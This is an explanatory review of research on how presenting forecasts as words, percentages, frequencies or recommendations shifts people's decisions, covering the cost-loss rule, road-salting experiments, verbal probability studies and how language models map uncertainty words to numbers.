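# How the presentation of AI forecasts affects people's willingness to act

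## What is an action threshold, and how can presentation affect it?

An AI forecast is a computer model's estimate of something a person does not yet know, such as whether the road will freeze tonight or whether a borrower will repay. The person who receives it often has to choose between taking a precaution, which requires money, time or effort, and risking a loss if a bad event happens. A person's action threshold is the probability of that event above which they take the precaution. Thresholds differ between people, often for good reasons. The same estimate can be presented as a word, a percentage, a story or an instruction, and some of these forms may prompt action where others do not.

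Weather forecasts are the largest case. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 programme in which India's agriculture ministry sent 38 million farmers weekly probabilities for the start of the monsoon rains in their area. In *AI forecasting for smallholder farmers* (2026), the OpenAI Foundation commits $60 million to bringing AI forecasts to 100 million farmers within three years. Lenders, hospitals and courts use risk scores, which estimate the chance that a person will default, fall ill or miss a court date. For example, some American judges see a score called the Public Safety Assessment before they rule on bail. People now also ask chatbots for odds. Google's Gemini will give a percentage for most things a user asks about, and for the weather it can draw on Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext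 3*, a global model that produces a new forecast every hour.

### The cost-loss rule

Meteorologists have had a simple account of when to act on a forecast since the early twentieth century. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, derives it as follows. Protection costs *C*, whether or not the bad event happens, and prevents a loss *L*. The event has probability *q*. Someone who protects pays *C* for certain. Someone who does not protect pays *L* with probability *q* and otherwise nothing, which comes to *qL* on average. Protecting is cheaper when *C* < *qL*, or

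*q* > *C*/*L*.

This is the cost-loss rule, and *C*/*L* is the action threshold of a person who wants the lowest average cost.

Psychologists have turned the rule into a game called the road-salting task. Roulston and colleagues devised it in 2006, and LeClerc (2014) adapted it in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*. The player manages a company that keeps a town's roads free of ice. On each of 120 nights, the player sees a forecast of the overnight low, decides whether to salt, and then learns the actual temperature. Salting costs $1,000 a night. If the player doesn't salt and the temperature falls to 32°F (0°C) or below, the penalty is $6,000. The budget is $36,000 for each 30-night month, so a player who salts every night finishes with $24,000. LeClerc paid players a real dollar for every $1,000 above that amount, so they earned nothing by salting every night.

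The threshold is $1,000/$6,000, or 16.7%. Since the game uses whole percentages, a player who minimises expected cost salts at 17% and above. At a 10% chance of freezing, an untreated road costs $600 on average, $400 less than salting it. Mistakes close to the threshold cost little. At 17%, not salting costs an average of $20 more than salting, compared with $1,400 more at 40%.

One of LeClerc's sample forecasts gives an expected low of 35°F and a 20% chance of 32°F or less. A player who saw only the 35°F might well think the night safe. A player who saw the 20% as well would have reason to salt. (In an early report of these experiments, LeClerc and Joslyn (2011), in *The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making*, found that players did make better decisions when the forecast included its uncertainty.)

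The rule also holds when protection only partly works. If a freezing night still does $2,000 of damage to a salted road, salting prevents $4,000 of the $6,000 loss, and the threshold rises to $1,000/$4,000, or 25%. Richardson's general version amounts to *a*/(*a* + *s*), where *a* is the amount wasted by acting if the event does not happen and *s* is the amount saved by acting, minus the cost of acting, if it does. In this example *a* is $1,000 and *s* is $3,000.

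Real ratios of cost to loss tend to be low. Richardson collects published figures of 0.125 for gritting winter roads, 0.03 for drying raisins and 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards. A 10% chance of frost is therefore enough for an orchard grower to act but too little for a road crew. A forecaster who issues a single-value forecast, such as "frost" or "no frost" with no probability, has picked one threshold for both. In Richardson's analysis of five-day-ahead rain forecasts from the winter of 2001–02, users with a cost-loss ratio below 0.2 or above 0.6 gained nothing from the single-value forecast. Probabilities from the same forecasting system benefited a much wider range of users. But that calculation assumes that every user acts at exactly the right threshold, and people may not.

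### What an observed threshold reveals

The rule can also be used in reverse, to estimate from someone's threshold how they weigh a loss against the cost of protection, which people seldom state. Someone who minimises expected cost and starts to act at probability *t* behaves as if the loss were 1/*t* times the cost of protection. A road manager who salts from 10% upwards treats a frozen road as ten times as bad as the salt bill, which in the game would mean a penalty of $10,000. Waiting until 30% would imply a penalty of about $3,333.

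The number needs careful interpretation, though, because a manager who salts at 10% may know that the penalty is $6,000 and simply dislike risk. Suppose every night in a month has a 16% chance of freezing. Never salting costs $28,800 on average and salting every night costs $30,000, so the rule favours not salting. But if the nights are independent, the cost of never salting has a standard deviation of about $12,000, and the budget is only $36,000. A manager could reasonably pay the extra $1,200 for a predictable bill. Stephenson (2025) extends the cost-loss analysis to address this risk by deriving the variance of total losses as well as their expected size.

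Richardson handles such preferences with utility, a scale of how good each outcome is for the person concerned. The best outcome (no cost) has a utility of 1 and the worst (the full loss) has a utility of 0. The threshold is then 1 minus the utility of paying for protection. If paying $1,000 has a utility of 0.9, the manager salts when the forecast probability is 10% or higher. A change in her risk appetite, meaning how much risk she is willing to accept for a given gain, moves the threshold even if her beliefs stay the same. She may also act as if a stated 10% were a larger or smaller chance, which psychologists call probability weighting. That too would show up as an odd ratio.

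Survey evidence suggests that people's thresholds vary and are only loosely related to the stakes. For *Understanding the Use of Forecast Uncertainty Information in Decision Making*, Morss, Lazo and Demuth surveyed 1,465 Americans in 2006. About half named the chance of rain at which they would move a picnic indoors, and the rest named the chance of frost at which they would cover their garden plants. Answers varied widely, and the garden answers had extra peaks at both ends of the scale, 10% and 100%. Taken literally, a threshold of 10% means that someone values their plants at ten times the trouble of covering them, and a threshold of 100% means that they value them at no more than that trouble.

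The same respondents then imagined managing a reservoir or an orchard that stood to lose $100,000. Protection cost $10,000 for some and $20,000 for others, so the cost-loss rule puts their thresholds at 10% and 20%. The two groups chose protection about equally often. Morss and colleagues point out that each respondent saw only one price and had no money at stake, either of which could explain the result. Still, the result is a reason not to treat the cost-loss ratio implied by someone's choices as a considered valuation, because it describes how they behaved in one setting.

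### Why a calibrated forecast does not settle what to do

The cost-loss rule is reliable only if the stated probabilities are calibrated, meaning that events forecast at a given probability happen that often. For example, a fifth of all nights with a 20% forecast should freeze. LeClerc designed the salting game's forecasts to be calibrated, as far as a small set of nights allowed. About 11% of the nights with a stated chance between 10% and 16% froze. The raw probabilities from AI models are not always calibrated. Aitken and colleagues found that those from NGCM, a Google weather model, were overconfident, and corrected this by blending AI rainfall forecasts with a statistical model of past monsoons.

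A calibrated forecast can still be a poor one. Around 18° north in India, the historical record gives a 9% chance that the rains begin in the week after June 26. That figure is calibrated across all years, but the chance is 42% in years when the rains have not come by June 26, which any farmer can see. A farmer with a threshold of 30% would act on the 42% figure but not the 9% one. Aitken and colleagues therefore compared their forecasts with what farmers could already work out for themselves, and held that only forecasts that did better should be issued.

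Even an excellent probability leaves out what is at stake for the person reading it. Aitken and colleagues give the example of a 30% chance of a false start to the rains, in which early showers give way to a dry spell that kills young crops. A farmer who depends on the harvest for a living may find planting too risky, while a neighbour with a secure income from another job may reasonably plant. The forecaster cannot know these circumstances, and so cannot work out the right action for both farmers, however accurate the forecast is.

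How much a given error matters also depends on the user. If a forecaster announces 30% when the true rate is 50%, the cost-minimising salt manager loses nothing, because she salts either way. A smaller error, announcing 14% when the true rate is 20%, leads her to leave the road untreated because the two figures fall on opposite sides of her threshold. That costs her $200 more on average than salting.

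*Evaluating Weather Forecasts from a Decision Maker's Perspective* (Raeth and Ludwig, 2025) compared a physics-based European model with an AI model, ArchesWeatherGen, on forecasts for 2021. It tested them for decision calibration, which a forecast meets when the cost it implies for the best action matches the cost the user then incurs. The two models had similar overall scores for temperature. On a simulated decision about protecting crops from frost, the AI model did better for plants that die only at low temperatures, but its lead shrank or reversed for more delicate plants. The study used equations that always chose the action with the lowest expected cost, so it tested the quality of the forecasts and doesn't show how people would have acted on them.

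### Three routes from presentation to action

What people do with a forecast depends on more than the number the model produced. A simple description has the reader form a belief *b* by averaging the forecast with what they thought already:

*b* = *w* × *m* + (1 − *w*) × *r*, and the reader acts if *b* > *t*.

Here *m* is the probability the reader takes the message to mean, *r* is the probability the reader would have believed without it, *w* is the weight the reader gives the forecaster, from 0 to 1, and *t* is the action threshold. Real people may not average this way, but the formula separates *m*, *w* and *t*, each of which a change of presentation could alter.

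Suppose a manager who decides when to salt the roads looks at the sky and estimates a 10% chance of a freeze. She then sees a forecast of 25%, gives it the same weight as her own estimate, and arrives at 17.5%, which is just high enough for her to salt. Any of three changes would lead her not to salt.

| What the presentation changes | Reading | Weight | Belief | Threshold | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
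| Nothing | 25% | 0.5 | 17.5% | 16.7% | Salt |
| The reading | 20% | 0.5 | 15% | 16.7% | Leave |
| The weight | 25% | 0.4 | 16% | 16.7% | Leave |
| The threshold | 25% | 0.5 | 17.5% | 20% | Leave |

Readers' interpretation of a forecast changes most obviously when a phrase such as "some risk of frost" replaces the numerical probability, because each reader then has to supply a number. Readers also have to estimate the probability themselves when a forecast gives only a single value. In the survey by Morss and colleagues, 72% of respondents in the orchard scenario chose to protect the fruit when the forecast low was 33°F, although damage began only below 32°F, so they evidently assumed the temperature might fall lower than forecast.

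The weight people give a forecast may change if one format looks more expert or more candid than another. For example, players in the salting game had more trust in forecasts that included their uncertainty.

A change in the threshold is the hardest of the three to see because the reader's beliefs don't change. An instruction to salt might lower a manager's threshold because a freeze would be harder to excuse if she had ignored the advice. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) reports that risk scores can change how people weigh risk against other goals. A manager may have good reason to move her threshold if a recommendation draws on information about costs that she lacked.

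### Telling the routes apart

In the table, the manager leaves the road untreated in three cases, and someone who watched only her decisions could not tell them apart. Under the cost-loss rule, she acts when *q* × *L*/*C* is greater than 1, so her choices would stay the same if her belief doubled and the loss as she sees it halved. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) treats this as a known trade-off in economic theory, where recovering someone's beliefs in full requires either much richer data than choices or an assumption about the person's preferences.

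Court decisions show the same ambiguity. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) summarises a study by Stevenson and Doleac of risk scores in felony sentencing in Virginia, which found that judges were lenient towards young defendants despite their high scores. The judges may have doubted the scores for young people, or they may have believed the scores and thought youth a reason for mercy. Either could lead to the same sentences. An unchanged decision is no easier to interpret. The 2026 paper also describes a randomised trial by Imai and colleagues in which the Public Safety Assessment had little overall effect on judges' decisions. Judges may have ignored the score, or it may have pushed different judges in opposite directions, leaving a small average effect.

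Aitken and colleagues argue that the right test of a forecast's value is whether it changes decisions. Profits are a misleading measure, they say, because a cautious farmer may respond to a good forecast by buying drought-tolerant seed that yields less on average, and be better off for the protection. Their test requires that farmers correctly understand the forecast. Whether they do is the open question for anyone studying presentation, since a message that frightened farmers into a false belief would also change their decisions.

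An experiment that separates the routes has to randomly assign readers to different presentations of the same underlying probability. It has to record each reader's own estimate before the forecast arrives, the probability they think the forecaster gave, their final estimate and their decision. The first three give the weight the reader put on the forecast, which in the example above is (17.5 − 10)/(25 − 10), or 0.5. To locate the threshold, the experiment also needs decisions at many different probabilities, with the costs held constant. Researchers can then compare people who hold the same final belief but saw different presentations. If one group acts more often than the other, the threshold has moved.

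Final beliefs are the hardest of these to measure accurately. Economists often pay people by a proper scoring rule, a formula under which a truthful report earns the most on average. *Identification of misreported beliefs* notes that researchers tend to use these rules without asking whether the person's preferences depend on which outcome occurs. For example, a bonus might be worth more to the salt manager on a night when it freezes and she has to pay a $6,000 penalty, which would give her a motive to overstate the chance of a freeze and collect more on that night. LeClerc's players rated their trust and guessed the temperature every night, but a guess of 34°F does not show how likely the player thought 32°F was.

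## Do words, percentages and frequencies lead to different decisions?

A forecaster who thinks a road has a 20% chance of freezing could give that figure, or write that the road freezes on 20 out of 100 such nights, that a freeze is "unlikely", or that there is "a small chance" of one. Under the cost-loss rule, the format doesn't affect the decision as long as the reader takes all four to mean 20%. In practice, forecasters mostly use verbal probabilities (chances given in words). In one sample of tweets from the US National Weather Service, 99.9% of the probabilistic forecasts used words. *Words or Numbers?* (Bodenberger and Thommes, 2025) reviews evidence that recipients prefer numbers, while senders like words partly because vagueness protects their credibility when a forecast turns out wrong.

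### Numbers and support for risky action

Intelligence agencies have a more principled reason for using words. They worry that an official who reads "65%" will mistake an analyst's subjective judgement for a measurement and act on it too readily. A 2007 US intelligence estimate on Iraq said that precise numerical ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend".

*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this worry on 407 national security officials, most of them senior American military officers, and on 1,458 members of the public recruited online. Respondents read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike or a plan to help local forces fight an insurgency. In the hostage case, ISIS was holding three American aid workers, and analysts thought it "likely" that they were in a particular compound in Syria. Some respondents, chosen at random,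 saw every probability as one of seven terms, from "remote" to "almost certainly", and the others saw percentages. Each scenario also had pessimistic, neutral and optimistic versions of the operation's prospects. Respondents then rated, on seven-point scales, how strongly they supported the operation and how strongly they supported waiting for more information.

Percentages made people more cautious than words did. Among the online respondents, average support for acting was 0.45 points lower with percentages than with words, and 0.75 points lower in the neutral versions. The 199 officials saw only the neutral hostage case. Their support for acting averaged 5.33 with words and 4.52 with percentages, while their support for waiting averaged 3.14 with words and 4.11 with percentages. Both gaps are about half a standard deviation, which psychologists conventionally call a medium-sized effect.

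The other 208 officials judged all three cases, and numbers had a much weaker effect on them. Numbers lowered their support by 0.10 points overall, which could easily be chance (*p* = 0.49). Only one of the nine combinations of case and version, the neutral hostage rescue, showed a clear drop, of 0.92 points. The experiment therefore doesn't support the fear that numbers make officials rash, and its evidence that numbers restrain them comes almost entirely from one hostage scenario.

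Friedman and colleagues leave open why numbers had this effect. The percentages may have been worse news than the words. The researchers had divided the probability scale into seven equal parts and converted each term to roughly the middle of its part, so "unlikely" became 35%. But a 1990 review by Mosteller and Youtz, which pooled 20 earlier studies, found that people typically read "unlikely" as 16%.

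| Statement in the neutral hostage case | Term | Percentage shown | Typical reading of the term |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The hostages are at the compound | Likely | 65% | 69% |
| If so, the rescuers get them out alive | Very likely | 80% | 85% |
| The raid wounds or kills US soldiers | Even chance | 50% | 50% |
| The raid wounds or kills civilians | Unlikely | 35% | 16% |
| If the raid fails, ISIS kills the hostages | Almost certainly | 95% | 86% |

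Wherever the last two columns differ, the percentage makes the raid look worse. Multiplying the first two rows gives a 52% chance of a successful rescue from the percentages and 59% from the typical readings of the words. The chance of harming civilians is more than twice as high in the percentages as in the typical readings. Respondents in the word condition saw a diagram of the seven terms in order, which may have pulled their readings towards the intended values, but nobody asked them how they interpreted the words. The experiment therefore can't separate a change in how people read the forecast from a change in the threshold at which they would act.

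Using percentages did make some forecasters less accurate. In a second experiment, Friedman and colleagues had respondents estimate the probabilities of 35 statements about world affairs. Officials who answered in percentages scored 14% worse on accuracy than those who picked from the seven terms, mainly because their estimates were too close to 0% or 100%. Among the better half of forecasters, there was no reliable difference.

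### How readers translate words

Misreadings on this scale are common. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues showed 924 people sentences from US intelligence reports, such as one stating that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" continue to deteriorate. Participants gave the lowest, best and highest probabilities they thought the writers meant. The researchers compared each person's range with the official range for the term. The two ranges overlapped by 32% on average when participants had no guidance, and by 66% when the official range appeared in brackets beside the word. A link to a table of definitions and a pop-up note made little difference.

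If a forecast gives a numeric range, it may not need a word such as "likely" as well. An experiment with 1,202 participants tested this with NATO's scale, on which "unlikely" means 10% to 40% and "likely" means 60% to 90%. Participants read a forecast about the fate of 1,000 displaced civilians that contained the word, the range or both. Readers of the range alone were as close to the intended meaning as readers who had both, and readers of the word alone were much further from it. The median estimate among readers of the word alone was around 50% for both "likely" and "unlikely". Many of them answered exactly 50%, and 11% of the word group also gave about 50% as both the lowest and the highest value the analyst could have meant. They may not have associated the word with any number.

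People tend to average several numerical forecasts of the same event, but when several advisers call an event "likely", they tend to conclude that it is very likely. Someone who asks three chatbots the same question and gets "likely" from each could therefore become more certain than any of the three answers warranted.

These findings all concern how people read a forecast, the first of the three routes to a decision. Reading "unlikely" as 35% rather than 16% is enough to reverse the road manager's decision, because her threshold is 16.7%.

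### When the reader gets the number right

Bodenberger and Thommes tested whether describing a probability in words still affects decisions when readers correctly understand the number it stands for. Their 200 British participants each drew five lottery tickets, which paid either £2 or nothing. Of these participants, 51 saw the chance of winning as a percentage, and the other 149 saw it as a phrase from the vocabulary of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, such as "likely" for 75%.

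For each ticket, participants named the lowest price at which they would sell it. A computer then generated a random offer and bought the ticket if the offer was higher than that price. Under this procedure, people do best by naming the price at which they would be equally happy with the money or the ticket. Afterwards, the word group said what number they thought each phrase meant.

A ticket with a 75% chance of winning pays 150 pence on average. People who saw "75%" asked for 154 pence and people who saw "likely" asked for 140. When the analysis included only people who took "likely" to mean 75% to 80%, the gap was 23 pence after adjustment for age and other differences. This suggests that misreading the word did not cause the gap. Equivalent analyses found a gap of 14 pence for tickets with a 50% chance and no clear difference at 1%, 25% and 99%.

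Bodenberger and Thommes attribute the gap to ambiguity aversion, a dislike of gambles whose odds are unclear. Someone who guesses correctly that "likely" means 75% still can't be sure of it, and will sell the ticket for less. That would be a lower risk appetite, and the result is the most direct evidence here that wording can move the threshold. The evidence is fairly thin, though, because only 51 people saw numbers, and in the full sample the differences at 50% and 75% fall just short of statistical significance (*p* is about 0.08 for both).

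Numbers made people more willing to gamble in this experiment, whereas they made people warier in the hostage case. Friedman and colleagues had considered that numbers might encourage action because people are averse to ambiguity. The two results are easier to reconcile if the percentages in the hostage case suggested worse odds than the words did, since the lottery analysis largely removed that problem. The experiments also differ in many other ways, including whether anyone had money at stake.

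People's willingness to gamble also doesn't translate directly into willingness to act. For the road manager, leaving the road unsalted is the gamble, so if she dislikes ambiguity, a forecast in words should make her salt sooner. But other research that Bodenberger and Thommes cite finds ambiguity aversion mainly where people stand to gain and the probability is moderate or high, whereas a freeze is an improbable loss. The lottery result therefore may not apply to her.

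### Directionality

"Unlikely" and "a small chance" can both mean 20%, yet a friend who says there is a small chance she'll come to dinner gives you more reason to set a place than one who says it's unlikely. Linguists and psychologists call this directionality. "Unlikely" and "doubtful" draw attention to the event not happening, while "possible" and "a small chance" draw attention to it happening. Percentages, even low ones, generally do the latter. A word and its equivalent percentage can therefore differ in direction at low probabilities, but they agree at high ones, where "likely" and "75%" both draw attention to the event happening.

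Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, used this difference to predict when an adviser would seem credible. In two experiments, with 258 and 601 participants, people imagined consulting a financial adviser about a company's stock. The adviser told some participants that a substantial rise was "unlikely" or had about a 20% chance, and told others that it was "likely" or had about a 70% chance (25% and 75% in the second experiment). Participants then learned that they had followed the advice, found out what the stock had done, and rated the adviser.

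When the stock rose after a low forecast, the adviser who had said "unlikely" lost more credibility than the one who had given a number, by 0.96 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.80 in the second. When the stock didn't rise, the adviser who had said "unlikely" was more credible, by 0.80 and 0.46 standard deviations. At high probabilities, the format made no difference in either experiment. This strong pattern has replicated once, in the same laboratory.

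In the second experiment, participants also rated the adviser's recommendation as clearer when he used words, and the probability as clearer when he used numbers. On average, they took "unlikely" to mean a 48% chance, far above the 25% that the other group saw. So a smaller perceived chance doesn't explain why the word sounded like advice not to buy.

Credibility affects how much weight a reader gives the next forecast, which is the second route. This isn't clearly a reason to avoid words. If a well-calibrated forecaster calls 20% chances "unlikely", the events won't happen four times in five, and each time the forecaster may gain more credibility than if they had given a number. Participants in Collins and Mandel's experiments each saw only one forecast, so the experiments don't show how gains and losses of credibility accumulate.

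The earlier experiments also don't show what people would have decided, because participants were told whether they had invested. Four further experiments, with 201, 439, 435 and 696 participants, examined decisions after a forecast from a hypothetical financial expert. At low probabilities, people drew more pessimistic conclusions from words than from equivalent numbers. They inferred that the expert was making a recommendation that matched the direction of the wording, and these inferences statistically accounted for the effect on their decisions.

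An inferred recommendation could affect a decision in more than one way. A reader who hears "unlikely" as "don't buy" may lower her estimate of the stock's chances. Or she may keep her estimate but defer to the expert on whether such odds are worth taking, which changes her threshold for buying. The same ambiguity arises when an adviser states a recommendation outright. The paid lottery offers only weak evidence that direction affects choices. Tickets described as "unlikely" to win fetched 89 pence and tickets with a 25% chance fetched 98 pence, a difference that was as predicted but could easily be due to chance.

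If the effect does hold for protective decisions, a road manager would be more likely to salt the road when told there is "a small chance" of a freeze than when told a freeze is "unlikely", even though a forecaster could defend either wording as accurate.

### Twenty out of a hundred

Giving the same risk as a frequency rather than a percentage can change people's decisions. In part of the research for *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication* (Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor, 2000), clinicians read another expert's assessment of a psychiatric patient called Mr Jones and decided whether to discharge him from hospital. *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making*, by Slovic, Peters and colleagues, reports the results. When clinicians read that 20 out of every 100 patients like Mr Jones would commit an act of violence, 41% refused to discharge him. When they read that patients like him had a 20%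 chance of doing so, 21% refused.

A clinician who follows the cost-loss rule and keeps a patient in hospital because of a 20% risk of violence is treating an act of violence as at least five times as bad as keeping the patient there. The wording alone changed whether about one in five clinicians acted on that judgment.

Follow-up studies suggested that the difference arose because people given the percentage pictured one person who was unlikely to hurt anybody, while people given the frequency pictured the violent patients among the hundred. One response to the frequency was "Some guy going crazy and killing someone". Slovic and colleagues describe this as imagining the numerator and neglecting the denominator. They compare it with an experiment by Denes-Raj and Epstein in which people could win a dollar by drawing a red jelly bean. Many chose a bowl with 7 red beans in 100 over a bowl with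 1 in 10, saying they knew the odds were worse but felt they had a better chance.

If people can know the odds and still choose against them, then frequencies don't affect decisions only by changing what readers think the forecast means. The 2000 studies also suggest this. Clinicians gave lower estimates of violence on average when they used frequencies, but at any given estimate, they rated the patient as a higher risk if they had used a frequency scale. The scale seems to have changed how tolerable they found a 20% chance, and therefore the threshold for acting, although a rating of "risk" may mix probability with severity.

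The effect has replicated only in part. Monahan, Heilbrun and colleagues surveyed 226 clinical psychologists with an interest in forensic work for *Communicating violence risk* (2002). Frequencies again led to more cautious decisions, and so did vivid descriptions of the violence, but only among those who worked in forensic facilities. These clinicians may find violent patients easier to picture. The results give little reason to expect a 20-point gap among readers in general.

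Frequencies also don't push every kind of choice in the same direction. *The Format in Which Uncertainty Information Is Presented Affects Decision Biases* describes a computer task in which people chose between gambles. They saw the chances as percentages, as frequencies such as 16/20, or as samples of 20 outcomes. The task measured two well-known inconsistencies. In the common-ratio effect, people who prefer a sure prize to a gamble for a larger one often switch when both chances of winning shrink by the same factor. In the common-consequence effect, people switch when an outcome shared by both options changes. Percentages weakened the common-ratio effect and strengthened the common-consequence effect. A designer who chose percentages to make users more consistent might therefore make them less consistent, depending on the decision.

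### Gains, losses and relative risks

A forecaster can also describe the outcome differently without changing the probability. In Tversky and Kahneman's classic 1981 problem, respondents chose between two programmes to fight a disease that threatened to kill 600 people. When the choice was between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, 72% chose the certain option. When the same choice was described as 400 certain deaths or a one-in-three chance that nobody would die, only 22% did. This framing effect is one of the better-established results in the field. The Many Labs project repeated the problem with 36 groups of participants in 2014 and found the effect again, at about half its original size.

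Because the problem states every probability, the effect is usually interpreted as a change in people's appetite for risk. On this view, people avoid gambles when the options look like gains and accept them when the options look like losses. Some critics reply that readers take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, so part of the effect would come from how they interpret the wording. The NATO experiment provides indirect evidence. Its forecasts were that half of the civilians would survive or that half would die, and this difference in wording didn't change the probability that readers thought the analyst meant. That result is consistent with framing affecting the threshold, though the participants didn't choose between a certain outcome and a gamble.

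The difference between relative and absolute risk is more straightforward. A relative risk compares two probabilities without giving either. News reports have claimed, for example, that two soft drinks a week nearly double the risk of pancreatic cancer, but a reader who doesn't know the original risk can't tell how much that matters. Under the cost-loss rule, a measure that cuts the probability of a loss *L* from *q*₀ to *q*₁ saves (*q*₀ − *q*₁) × *L* on average, so its value depends on the absolute reduction. In the salting game, where a frozen road costs $6,000, a road coating that halved the chance of a freeze would save $1,200 on average on a night when the chance fell from 40% to 20%, but only $60 when it fell from 2% to 1%. A manager who paid $500 for the coating would therefore gain on average on the first night and lose on the second, even though "halves the risk" would be accurate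 on both.

People respond more to the more impressive figure. A 2011 Cochrane review pooled the available experiments and found that relative risk reductions were more persuasive than absolute ones by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, though people understood them no better. The natural explanation is that relative figures leave out the baseline, so readers have to supply their own and may assume it is high.

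### The words that language models use

Chatbots usually express uncertainty in words, so the model turns its estimate into a word, and the reader turns that word into an estimate of their own. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 language models, from small open ones to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to put a number from 0 to 100 on each of 11 such expressions. Each model answered ten times for each expression, and the researchers compared the averages with the human readings that Mosteller and Youtz had collected.

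The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do, and agreed with them closely on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". For the expressions in between, the models tended to give higher numbers than people. The largest gap was for "possible", at about 51 for the models and 37 for people. For "likely" and "unlikely", the models' numbers averaged about five points higher. The evidence is weak for the claim in the paper's abstract that the problem lies with negative words such as "unlikely". The extra inflation for negative words averaged 2.1 points, at the edge of statistical significance, and it wasn't significant when the models also had to explain their answers.

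A five-point gap between the probability a chatbot estimates and the one a reader infers can change a decision. If a chatbot estimates a 21% chance of a freeze and calls it "unlikely", a road manager who takes that to mean 16% may leave the road untreated, even though she would have salted it at 21%. This example assumes that the model chooses words on the same scale it uses to interpret them. Petridis and colleagues tested this assumption by giving each model a number, asking for a word, and then asking in a separate query what number the word stood for. GPT-5.5's answers differed from the original numbers by an average of 4.5 points. GPT-5.4 nano, a small model built for speed, was off by an average of 27 points, a larger error than it would have made by answering "50" every time.

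The number a language model assigns to an expression of uncertainty may also depend on the subject. Petridis and colleagues describe work by Belem and colleagues, who found that models assign a higher number to the same expression when they treat the accompanying statement as true, and that this bias is much larger in models than in people.

Petridis and colleagues recruited no human readers, and their human benchmark dates from well before chatbots existed. Their conclusion that users will underestimate the probabilities behind a model's words is therefore a prediction from two separate sets of translations. Testing it would require giving people a model's own hedged answers, recording the probabilities they infer, and then observing what they do. If the prediction is right, the obvious remedy is to print the number beside the word, which worked for intelligence reports.

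## Is it better to give the odds or a recommendation?

A forecaster can also recommend an action, such as "Salt the road tonight," instead of giving the odds. The road manager then doesn't have to interpret a probability and compare it with her costs. Many officials would like more of this kind of help. LeClerc quotes Major General Michael Walsh of the US Army Corps of Engineers, who told a meeting of atmospheric scientists in 2013, "We need less data and more decision-level information."

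People often disregard instructions, though, even when the danger is extreme. As Hurricane Ike approached the US Gulf Coast in 2008, officials warned of "certain death" for those who stayed, but about 40% of residents under evacuation orders did not leave. *Communicating Weather Uncertainty* (Grounds, 2016) collects similar figures from other disasters. Only 42% of the residents interviewed after hurricanes Hugo and Andrew had obeyed orders to leave. In the tornado seasons of 2009 to 2011, people inside a warned area were no more likely to take shelter than people elsewhere in the same county. These figures don't show that odds would have worked better, because people who stay may lack a car or somewhere to go. Laboratory games remove those obstacles, so researchers can use them to compare odds and instructions directly.

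### Advice in the salting game

In *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*, Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) used the road-salting game to make that comparison. In each of three 120-night experiments, some players saw only the expected overnight low. Others also saw its uncertainty in one of several formats, advice on whether to salt, or both.

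Players who saw the odds trusted the forecast more and made better decisions. They salted more often when it was needed and less often when it wasn't, so they earned more on average. Players who saw the temperature and the advice but no odds did no better than players who saw only the temperature. The advice was sound and following it took no arithmetic, so these players must often have overruled it.

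No group kept closely to the 17% threshold. All of them salted more often as the chance of a freeze rose, including those who had to guess that chance from the temperature. The most common mistake, Grounds notes, was to gamble by leaving the road untreated when the odds favoured salting. LeClerc suggests that this may be a framing effect, since both options in the game lose money.

The odds helped most when the forecasts were least accurate. As forecast errors grew, players who saw only a temperature became reluctant to salt, while players who saw the odds were less reluctant. This matters for severe weather because a warning that leaves enough time to evacuate has to go out while the forecast is still unreliable.

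It is less clear whether advice adds anything once people have the odds. In their 2011 conference report, LeClerc and Joslyn found that players given both advice and the odds did no better than players given the odds alone, but the 2012 article reports that players given both did best.

Grounds ran three further studies with the salting task to test whether odds help only people who are comfortable with numbers. More numerate players made better decisions, but she found no group that numerical odds substantially harmed.

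### False alarms

Players ignore correct advice partly because it often looks wrong afterwards. On a night with a 20% chance of freezing, the manager should salt the road, yet four out of five such nights stay above freezing. A player who saw "20%" has no reason to be surprised by a mild night, but one who saw only "salt the road" has spent $1,000 for nothing on the forecaster's instructions and may be less willing to pay next time. Psychologists call this loss of compliance the cry wolf effect.

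LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, used the salting task to measure the cry wolf effect. Players saw a temperature forecast and advice from a decision aid, and the researchers varied how often the aid recommended salt on nights that did not freeze. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, 354 students took part, and the study was the first controlled experiment to find evidence of the effect in decisions about the weather. The effect was moderate. Both very high and very low false alarm rates led to worse decisions, and lowering the rate slightly made no significant difference. Adding a probability to the forecast improved both compliance and the quality of decisions.

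Too few false alarms can do harm because a decision aid can avoid them only by giving no warning on nights when a freeze is possible but unlikely. Suppose the aid recommended salt only when the chance of freezing reached 50%. Most of its warnings would come true, but it would also advise against salting at 49%, when an untreated road costs $2,940 on average and salt costs $1,000. When protection is cheap compared with the loss, good advice produces frequent false alarms, and a forecaster who wants to keep people's trust does better to explain them than to eliminate them. Forecasters can partly do this in advance by giving the probability.

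### Usual and exceptional actions

Recommendations had a particular strength in another game, although the salting results make them look useless. Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, had 240 students play 100 rounds each. In every round, players could either pay a fixed amount or risk losing 100 tokens. Half of them had to pay 25 tokens and the others 75, so the thresholds were 25% and 75%. All players knew that the chance of a loss would average 50% over the game. Some had no other information. The rest saw the chance of a loss in that round, a recommendation such as "take the risk", or both. The instructions explained that following the advice would earn the most money on average, though it could turn out wrong in any given round.

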